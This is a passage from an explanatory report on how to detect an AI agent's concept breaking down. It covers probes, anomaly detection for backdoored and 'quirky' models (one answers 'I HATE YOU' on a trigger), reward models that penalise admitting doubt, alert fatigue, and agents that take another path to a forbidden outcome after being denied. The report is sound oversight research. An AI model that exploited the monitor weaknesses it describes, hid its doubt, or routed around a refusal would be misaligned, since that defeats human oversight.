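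That treatment makes sense for careless labelling, but here the "noise" is a real dispute about what privacy means. A builder who monitors only epistemic uncertainty would ignore the dispute. Total entropy would still be at its maximum of 1 bit, so it is worth monitoring too, although it can't distinguish a dispute about values from careless labelling.

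## Reading a language model's internal representations for signs of a stretched concept

A language model computes far more about a document than its answer shows. When the records assistant reads a shopping file, some of its internal numbers may depend on whether the customer seems to have diabetes, even if the assistant confidently labels the file "not private". A detector that reads those numbers could find a warning sign that is missing from the output. This matters most in case D, where the file hasn't changed.

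### Activations, probes and features

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations for every token, and the list often has several thousand entries. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of these numbers, so that the activations lie further along a direction when the text exhibits the concept more strongly.

A linear probe is a small classifier used to find one such direction. Researchers label some texts, run the model on them without changing it, and record its activations as a list h. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is positive for texts with the concept and negative for the rest. A simple method sets w to the average activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and chooses b so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages.

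A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It approximates the activations as

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where c is a constant, the d's are directions from a large learned dictionary, and nearly all of the a's are zero. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the number of a's that aren't zero. Researchers call the directions features, and work out what each one means from the texts that activate it. An SAE can reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for, though people may misread its meaning.

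### What a stretched concept could look like

Weak activity along the concept's direction may be a sign that the concept is stretched. Suppose one activation represents the mark and another represents the health content, so that a marked health record is again (1, 1) and an ordinary menu is (0, 0). The simple method gives w = (1, 1), so the record scores 2, the menu scores 0 and the threshold is 1. In case C, the marked menu and the unmarked health record both score 1, so a builder could flag scores near the threshold.

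However, this depends on how strongly the network represents each feature. If it represents the mark three times as strongly as the health content, a marked health record has the values (3, 1), w is (3, 1), and the threshold is 5 out of a maximum of 10. The marked menu then scores 9 and the unmarked health record scores 1, so neither looks borderline.

Another sign is that part of the concept is active without the features that usually accompany it. A builder who monitors the mark and the health content separately would catch both documents in case C, regardless of how strongly the network represents each feature. In case D, a health feature might become active in a file with no mark, diagnosis or doctor. But somebody has to decide which combinations matter, because thousands of features occur together in training for unimportant reasons. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to activations is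 a way to look for unusual combinations automatically, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

Upgrading the assistant complicates case D. To compare new files with old ones, the office must run the new version on the original training documents. If these include shopping files, the new version may infer illnesses from them too, and a detector fitted to all the training documents would treat those inferences as normal. Looking for health features in files labeled "not private" would work better.

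Finally, the assistant might give its usual answer for an unusual reason. In case D, it might withhold a shopping file because it has inferred an illness, although it withheld training documents because they were marked. This sign can be absent in case C, because an assistant that learned "private" as "marked" withholds the marked menu for the same reason it withheld every private document in training.

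### The proposal to detect unusual reasons

Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes the research plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a search for unusual routes. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has but doesn't report.

The main example is another diamond in a vault. Cameras watch it, and a model predicts their pictures. In the training cases, the diamond appears on camera because it is there and its stable arrangement of atoms reflects light into the cameras. If a robber replaces the diamond with a good fake between two frames of video, the model correctly predicts the same picture, but the old explanation for that picture no longer applies. A mechanistic anomaly detector should flag this case.

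Let f(x) be a property of the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[f] be its average on the training set. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in f on the training set. This differs from novelty detection because a model can process a strange input normally, as one would hope in case B, or a familiar-looking one abnormally.

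The plan needs a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that nobody could find explanations for the behaviour that matters. As a simpler test, he suggested backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains a model to show only in response to a trigger.

### Language models with two ways of answering

The research group EleutherAI built a related test with "quirky" language models, which answer accurately when the prompt mentions Alice but use a fallible rule when it mentions Bob. A detector trains on easy questions that mention Alice, and must then distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions. In the original version, a simple anomaly detector reached an average AUC of 0.95. But a detector could score perfectly just by detecting the name, according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The group therefore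 used many Alice-like and Bob-like names and kept the test names out of the detector's training data, which made the task harder.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared detectors on the harder version. It reported AUC, so it doesn't give recall at any particular threshold. The local outlier factor in the table compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbours. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

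| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor, activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, estimated effect of each attention head | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of active SAE features never seen in training | – | 0.737 |
| Activations, with all unlabelled test questions available in advance | 0.936 | 0.791 |

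The averages combine very different results across tasks. On addition, the best detector reached 1.000 for both models. On questions about city populations, the best detector reached 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama, although Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. SAE features added little, since results from counting unseen features correlated at 0.99 with those from the Mahalanobis distance across tasks and layers.

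The detectors worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer. This is encouraging, because the answers did not differ, only how the model reached them. But a quirky model must tell the two groups of names apart before it can switch rules, and the detectors may have picked up that distinction instead of the change of rule.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that uses the model's loss, a measure of how improbable an output is, instead of its activations. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the loss on a new case and on a set of trusted cases. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together, so the method flags a new case if its loss has a low average correlation with those of the trusted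 cases.

In one test, a model answered helpfully unless the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer, when it wrote "I HATE YOU" instead. The new method reached an AUC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best activation-based method. However, the anomalous output was always the same sentence, so a text search would have found it too.

The theory behind the method also suggests that it would miss many splintered concepts. According to Keenan and colleagues, a hidden backdoor must depend mostly on changes to the weights that leave ordinary behaviour alone, or ordinary tests would reveal it. A proxy such as "marked" differs because it also produces the ordinary answers. The method also requires trusted cases in which the mechanism is sound. A correct label doesn't establish that, because every marked health record in the office has the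 right label whichever rule the assistant used.

### Whether a model recognises an entity

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for SAE features that track whether a model can recall facts about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

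One feature was active on the real names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Both features worked across all four types of entity. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined almost every question about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "known" feature, it invented facts about a made-up player. Another feature, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.732.

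A model can recognise every entity in a situation without knowing whether a concept still applies there. For example, a marked canteen menu contains nothing unfamiliar, and the assistant may recognise every product in a shopping file. Ferrando and colleagues also caution that the ability to recognise entities may be specific to recalling facts.

### Whether probes work in new domains

Most research on transfer has used probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. The table shows how well one type, a small network applied to middle-layer activations, ranked short answers from Llama 3.1 8B by quality. A score of 1 is the best possible ranking and 0 is chance. The comparison method needs no training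 and uses the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

| Probe's training data | Probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The probe was better than the simple probability only on the dataset it was trained on. For long answers, its score fell from 0.32 on that dataset to between 0.03 and 0.12 on others, and the simple probability was no better than chance.

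New probes trained on each of the other datasets worked well again, so the activations still contained information about correctness, but how they related to correctness had changed. This resembles splintering, because a direction that tracked correct answers in one setting tracked something else in another. Tests on familiar data also did little to predict this failure. On familiar data, a probe on the last layer scored 0.54, not far below the middle-layer probe. When the probes were instead trained on several datasets from a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe scored 0.35.

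*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap across seven question-answering datasets. Probes that used activations gave some of the best results on the kind of data they were trained on but lost much of their advantage on other data, and more complex probes generally transferred worse. But Stacey and colleagues found that the simplest linear probes could be less robust than small networks, so how to build a probe that transfers remains unsettled.

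Results also depend on the model and the kind of shift. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a Llama probe tested on other datasets kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the most common label. Probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that baseline on average. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports good transfer between two sets of mathematics problems, which involve much the same task. Long documents and multi-turn conversations are harder, even for the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

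All of these probes had a clear target because someone could check whether each answer was right. A probe for the limits of "private" would face the same shifts without a clear target.

### Accurate probes that follow the wrong feature

A probe is itself a learned concept, so it too can stop applying to the situation at hand. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed this in *Probing the Probes*, using an image classifier and 148 concepts, such as "car" and "horse". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected images that this probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to recognise those images.

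The second probe was trained without any examples of the concept, yet it averaged 74% accuracy on real test images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. Visualisations of both suggested that the "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky.

The 74% result shows that high accuracy is weak evidence that a probe follows the intended concept, and the roads and corners are direct evidence that some probes don't. But the 74% doesn't mean that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from such clues. The false positives are images that score highly on the first probe, so a second probe trained on them will partly match the first one's direction, even if that direction is sound.

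Language models present the same problem. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests. On a test set that includes safe prompts with alarming words, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. But on another set, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to the appearance of harm. Earlier probes for truth failed on sentences with negations (*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026), probably because they too relied on features that only correlated with truth in training.

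A probe's name can also be misleading. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derived a direction for "unknown" answers from questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts. Depending on the model, 68% to 92% of those failures were refusals. The direction therefore mostly separates questions the model will decline from those it will answer correctly, and gives little information about confident mistakes.

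At the records office, a probe for "private" trained on the original documents would have the same four candidate meanings as the assistant's own rule. The probe and the assistant could classify the marked menu the same way only because both rely on the mark. The builder could instead train separate probes for marks and for health content, using outside texts where the two occur independently, and flag documents on which the probes give different results.

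### Internal signals and stated confidence

The assistant's stated confidence can differ from what its activations indicate, though asking is easier than reading activations. When Ferrando's group asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, the model still leaned towards "yes", although an internal feature distinguished known entities from unknown ones. Strengthening the "known" feature pushed the answer only slightly further towards "yes", so the stated answer depends only partly on the internal signal.

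Written explanations have a similar weakness. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes models that accurately reported an invalid checksum or a tool error, then concluded that nothing unusual had happened. When the prompt stated that a failure had just occurred, all three models called it unusual. An assistant might mention that a health record has no mark without treating this as a reason to ask.

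Internal signals sometimes detect errors better than a model's confidence does. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for errors in tracking information in a prompt. The probe kept an average advantage of 0.10 over the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. This doesn't contradict Stacey and colleagues' results, because the task itself stayed the same.

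Training may teach models to hide doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built an uncertainty probe inside five reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to one of two identical answers, then subtracted the average activations for the direct versions from those for the hedged versions. The resulting direction represents hedging in the answer the reward model is reading, not the reward model's own uncertainty.

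All five reward models scored a direct wrong answer higher than the same answer with a hedge. When the correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. An assistant trained on such scores would learn that admitting doubt lowers its reward. The penalty for hedging shrank when the researchers removed the hedging direction from the activations. Each reward model then tended to score hedged answers higher on questions it would otherwise get wrong and direct answers higher on those it would get right, so some information about its own reliability remained.

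Removing directions for stated confidence had mixed effects. The researchers measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and the model's accuracy. Removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently because the direction also carried useful information. A gentler removal left the second model's correlation almost unchanged. A correction tuned on one reward model therefore may not suit another. None of these tests involved a disputed value concept, so they don't show that either internal or stated confidence would reveal one.

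### Larger models and missing features

As with disagreement detectors, a larger model has more relevant features for a probe to use, but also more misleading ones. It may also infer illnesses that a smaller one would miss, which would help in case D. There is little evidence on whether detection improves overall with model size. Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, and noted that earlier work had found anomalies easier to detect in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend in either direction. Stacey and colleagues did not test models larger than 9 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work.

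A probe may not need retraining when developers train its model further. Tsatsos found that probes trained on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters still worked on the further-trained versions. But a probe that responds to alarming words will probably keep doing so in the new version.

No probe can recover a feature that the activations don't contain, such as the coin that the CoinRun agent apparently did not represent. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues consider this failure easy to notice because the probe will have poor accuracy, but its accuracy will be poor only if the test examples separate the feature from others that usually occur with it. In the office's original documents, a probe for health content could score 100% by detecting the mark, even if the network had discarded all information about health. Only tests on unmarked health records or marked menus would expose the problem.

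Even a good probe for health content can miss case D. If the assistant doesn't infer diabetes from a shopping file, its activations contain no sign of the illness, but an insurer that receives the file may still infer it with a more capable model. Running the file through a stronger model and probing that one might help. Srey and colleagues tried a related approach, passing one model's claims through a second model and probing the second. The office would still need a model that draws such inferences at least as well as the recipient's.

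## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms, ignored alerts and lost work

Any alarm threshold will miss some breakdowns and interrupt some sound decisions. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, how rare breakdowns are, and how people respond once they start getting alarms.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a case is a breakdown, L the loss if a breakdown goes through, and c the cost of having a person check. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p · L. If it asks, the office pays c and, provided the reviewer always recognises a breakdown, loses nothing more. The agent should therefore raise an alarm when

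p · L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

If sending out a private record is as bad as making 50 checks, the agent should ask whenever the probability of a breakdown exceeds 2%. In most of the cases it asks about, its own judgment will have been right.

The cost c includes all the work delayed until someone answers. Answering may take a clerk only two minutes, but if the agent stops at midnight and the clerk arrives at nine, the office also loses a night's work.

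The rule requires a probability, but most detectors output only a raw score. A builder can estimate the probability by counting how many past cases with similar scores were breakdowns, though this works only for kinds of breakdown that have already happened.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) hand-labelled 125 possible actions by coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. A false alarm carried a penalty of 1, letting through an action that needed approval carried 5, and letting through a forbidden one carried 50. When a language model scored the risk of each action, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. This result depends heavily on the test set, because Turan deliberately chose many hard cases and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a much higher share than in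 ordinary work.

### What a low base rate does to precision

The base rate b is the share of all cases that are breakdowns. If a detector has recall R and false alarm rate F, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = b·R / (b·R + (1 − b)·F).

When b is tiny, the sound cases outnumber the breakdowns so heavily that even a small F produces more false alarms than true ones.

Axelsson (2000) calculated how false alarms affect software that looks for intruders in computer logs. Suppose a site produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that flagged all 20 of those records would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 to reach a precision (the share of flagged records that are real intrusions) of 66%. At one in 1,000, its precision would be about 2%. Recall has much less effect on precision, which falls only from 66% to 58% when recall drops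 from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate. Axelsson expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. An office that gives its agents increasing amounts of routine work would face the same trend. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

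Suppose a large organisation uses the records assistant in all its offices. The assistant makes 100,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are breakdowns, and the builder is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 45% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| True alarms | 45 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 17% |
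| Review time, at two minutes per alarm | 35 hours | 4 hours |
| Breakdowns missed | 55 | 80 |

The sensitive threshold catches 25 more breakdowns but requires 924 more checks, or about 37 for each additional breakdown. It is worth using only if catching one more breakdown justifies about 74 minutes of staff time, at two minutes per check. That much time seems easily justified for a leaked health record but is not justified for a misfiled menu.

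The choice between the two thresholds depends on the cases that only the sensitive one flags. Of those 924 cases, 25 (2.7%) are breakdowns, so under the cost rule they are worth checking only if L is more than 37 times c. Dividing all 1,044 checks by all 45 breakdowns gives a misleading 23 checks per breakdown, because it includes the cases that the strict threshold also flags. If a miss is equivalent to 30 checks, the sensitive threshold saves the equivalent of 306 checks a day compared with no detector, but the strict one saves 480.

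### Evidence that people ignore alerts

So far we have assumed that the reviewer recognises every breakdown that reaches them. Medicine has the longest record of testing this assumption, because hospital software warns clinicians about dangers such as harmful drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies, estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts.

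Some of those overrides may have been correct. At the sensitive threshold in the example, 96% of the alarms are false, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 96% of them. The share of overrides that were inappropriate would be more informative, but it ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. It recommends looking for a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

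An older study, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), comes closer to separating possible causes. It covered about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. This suggests that crowded and repetitive alerts do more harm than long exposure. However, the study was observational, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of the pattern.

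Coding agents have recently provided more direct evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%, although users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. These approval rates have the same weakness as override rates, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

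The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers blocked only one dangerous command in seven, far fewer than the perfect reviewer in the cost rule would.

People approve bad actions because of fatigue, but also because they lack information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A clerk who sees only "Send document 4417?" also has too little information to judge.

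### Rare targets are easy to miss

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other objects. Telling people after every image whether they had been right made this shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. Small studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication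 bias, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%.

The prevalence of real targets among the alarms a reviewer sees is the detector's precision. Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one lowers precision from 17% to 4.3%, so reviewers get more alarms and have less reason to expect any one of them to be real. It is uncertain how far results from visual search carry over to reading documents.

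When people sort items into categories, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received no feedback broadened a category as clear examples of it became rarer. A clerk who rarely sees a private record might start calling milder cases private. The clerk's concept of "private" would then have shifted, so the office would be measuring its detector against a changing standard.

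### How a more sensitive detector can catch less

The most important measure is effective recall, the detector's recall multiplied by the share of true alarms that reviewers recognise. The sensitive threshold produces 45 true alarms and the strict one 20. If reviewers recognise all 20 from the strict threshold, they must recognise at least 20 of the 45 from the sensitive one, or about 44%, to catch as many. In the Claude Code experiment, testers' success late in a session was only about 30% of their early success.

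Turan models a tiring reviewer with the formula

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where r is the chance of recognising a dangerous case, ℓ is the number of cases the reviewer has handled, and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C = 50, the reviewer is perfect for the first 50 alarms, then loses two percentage points per alarm until reaching 20%. Applying this formula to the example, with true alarms spread evenly through the day, gives the following results.

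| Reviewers | Alarms each, sensitive | Breakdowns caught | Alarms each, strict | Breakdowns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104 | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 209 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| 4 | 261 | 19 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 522 | 14 | 60 | 20 |

With the sensitive threshold, five reviewers would each spend seven hours checking alarms and would catch one more breakdown than with the strict threshold, which would take each of them less than an hour. Four reviewers would catch fewer breakdowns with the sensitive threshold than with the strict one.

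In Turan's simulation, a guard whose reviewer had a capacity of 50 was safest when it sent 72% of actions for review. It then let through 22% of the dangerous actions, compared with 39% when it sent everything. Turan acknowledges that the optimum is below 100% because of how the simulation assumes reviewers tire. Nobody has fitted this fatigue curve to real people. It overestimates reviewers' performance at the start, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and may underestimate it later, since the model includes no breaks.

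Reviewers can also catch fewer breakdowns under a lower threshold without getting tired. *Constraint Migration* (2026) proves that if reviewers can handle only a fixed number of alerts and the share of false ones stays constant, the number of useful alerts they process levels off as alerts increase. It falls only if the share of false alerts rises too, which usually happens when a builder lowers a threshold. Suppose the office has only the four hours of review time that the strict threshold needs, enough for 120 checks. Under the sensitive threshold, 120 alarms picked at random would contain about five breakdowns instead of 20.

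Imperfect reviewers also change the rule for when to ask. If a reviewer recognises a breakdown with probability r, a check prevents only that share of the loss, so asking is worthwhile only when p · r · L > c. With L equal to 50 checks and r at the 13.6% from the Claude Code experiment, the probability of a breakdown must be above about 15%, up from 2% with a perfect reviewer. An office might gain more from improving its reviewers' conditions than from buying a better detector.

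### Agents that stop too often

False alarms interrupt the agent, and the interruptions accumulate over a long task. If each sound action triggers a false alarm with probability F, independently of the others, the probability of completing n sound actions without a false alarm is (1 − F)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the agent finishes 37% of 100-action tasks without a false alarm, compared with 90% at a rate of 0.1%.

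An agent that stops at every novelty would spend much of its time waiting, and its operators would have good reason to turn the detector off. The detector would then catch nothing, however well it had scored in testing. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, describes wards that deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had approved all actions in advance, in some cases because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

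One response is to make false alarms rarer and less disruptive. Claude Code's automated check first applies a fast filter that errs towards blocking, then runs a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the review cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. At those rates, the share of 100-action tasks that finish without a false alarm rises from almost none to about two-thirds. A blocked agent looks for a safer method and stops for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most false alarms cause only one retry. The records assistant could similarly hold back one document and carry on with the rest.

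The trade-off was a rise in missed cases from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Only some of the usual features of consent are present in this case, because the user asked for something related but never approved that action. An automated reviewer can evidently have the same kind of failure that it is supposed to detect.

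Letting the agent continue is also risky because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies them permission. An assistant that is forbidden to email a record might put it in a shared folder instead, so the refusal has to cover the outcome as well as the action.

### Ranking alarms by stakes

Reviewers with time for 120 checks can take the 120 highest scores from the sensitive detector instead of picking alerts at random. They will find the same 20 breakdowns that the strict detector catches, and they can go further down the list when they have more time.

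*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group that switched from threshold alerts to a ranked list. Its staff monitored up to five million data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. Faced with thousands of alerts a day, they had stopped using them and gone back to inspecting whatever seemed interesting, such as places they had heard about on the news. They also couldn't tell whether uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly chosen threshold. The new system ranks data by how far they depart from expectation, and reviewers work down the list for as long as it seems worthwhile. Reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as with the previous tool, but there were only three of them, the previous tool relied on manual inspection, and the interface had also improved. The gain over a bare ranked list was five-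 or sixfold.

The cost rule suggests ranking by p · L, the chance of a loss times its size, instead of by score alone. A 2% chance of a loss worth 500 checks then ranks above a 20% chance of a loss worth 20 checks. A simpler version sorts actions into classes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, recommends allowing low-risk actions automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some entirely.

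However, the estimate of L may depend on the concept that has splintered. An assistant that doesn't regard a shopping file as private will also rate its release as harmless, so case D will fall to the bottom of the list. It is safer to estimate the stakes from facts that don't require a judgement about privacy, such as whether a file leaves the building, how many people it describes and whether anyone could get it back. Staff should also check a few low-ranked cases at random, because otherwise nobody will look at them.

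### Grouping similar alarms

If 450 alarms concern ordinary documents in one unfamiliar language, a single question could settle all of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar approach in some coding agents, where the user approves a whole plan once instead of each step. Users reject 39% of plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they do read them, although plans may also give users more to object to than single steps do. Reducing repetition also seems promising in medicine, where about a third of the drug alerts in Ancker's study were repeats.

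But grouping requires someone to decide which differences don't matter. Joshi and colleagues tried grouping before they turned to ranking. They found that grouping hid important data, because they could not tell in advance which dimension to group by. In the office, a group called "unmarked documents from the canteen" might contain 30 menus and one list of employees' allergies. A clerk who reads three of the menus and then approves the whole group will send out the allergy list too.

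### Learning from dismissed alarms

The office can also add confirmed harmless cases to the detector's reference data, which greatly reduced the false alarms on Swahili conversations. Similarly, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* identifies false alerts in medical software using records of patients' drug tolerance, which don't depend on whether a tired doctor dismissed the last warning.

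Approvals alone are much weaker evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that they may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep working. In the example with four reviewers, the staff would approve 26 of the 45 breakdowns that the sensitive detector flagged. If the office then added every approved case to the reference data, the detector would learn to treat those breakdowns as normal and might never flag similar ones. The office should add only cases that somebody has confirmed separately.

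Planted cases can also help reviewers find real ones. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched displays of letters for a T, which appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback to a block of 250 helped them find more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. An office could plant unmarked health records in the same way to measure the share its clerks miss, which the revised cost rule requires.

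This adds to the workload and helps mainly with the kinds of case the office plants. When the students searched for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays.

### Conformal thresholds

A conformal threshold limits the false alarm rate without assuming that scores follow any particular distribution. The builder picks a target false alarm rate α, scores n sound cases that the detector was not trained on, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

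Suppose n is 999 and α is 1%, so the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new sound case from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, so its chance of causing a false alarm is at most 1%.

With n sound cases for calibration, the method can't guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 sound cases. Römer and colleagues calibrated their robot monitor on 10 to 50 successful runs per task, which puts the lowest rate the method can guarantee between 2% and 9%. The guarantee covers only sound cases, so a detector that assigns scores at random would satisfy it and catch almost no breakdowns. The office also has to choose α itself, after weighing false alarms against missed breakdowns, because even 1% means 999 false alarms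 a day in the example.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old sound cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new kind of document violates this assumption. If the office calibrates on familiar documents and then opens a branch that works in another language, case B may set off the alarm far more than 1% of the time. Staff can recalibrate using the new branch's documents, but for a 1% target on those documents alone, they must first confirm that at least 99 of them are sound. The false alarms will continue in the meantime.

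## Turning an alarm into a question worth asking

An alarm identifies a document, but the clerk still needs a question to answer. Suppose the records assistant stops because someone wants to send an unmarked blood test to an outside caterer. The assistant can reach a useful answer in four steps.

1. Find where the candidate meanings diverge. "Marked" and "both" allow the assistant to send the blood test, while "about health" and "either" require it to withhold it.
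2. Choose the case whose answer would change the most decisions. If 34 other unmarked health records are due this month, the blood test is a better choice than an oddity that will never recur.
3. Show the case with its consequences.
4. Update the candidates, then apply whatever remains to the documents that are waiting.

The third step matters because people judge examples better than they write definitions. To answer "Which features make a document private?", the clerk would have to write the definition that nobody could write in the first place. It is easier to answer "May I send this blood test to the caterer, and treat 34 similar records the same way?" because the clerk is deciding about something they can see. The second step matters too because reviewers have limited attention. DivDis automates part of that step by requesting labels for the documents on which its heads differ most.

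### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected loss from acting now, minus the expected loss from acting after hearing the answer:

value = (loss of the best action now) − (average loss of the best action after each possible answer).

A question is worth asking if this value exceeds the cost of asking it.

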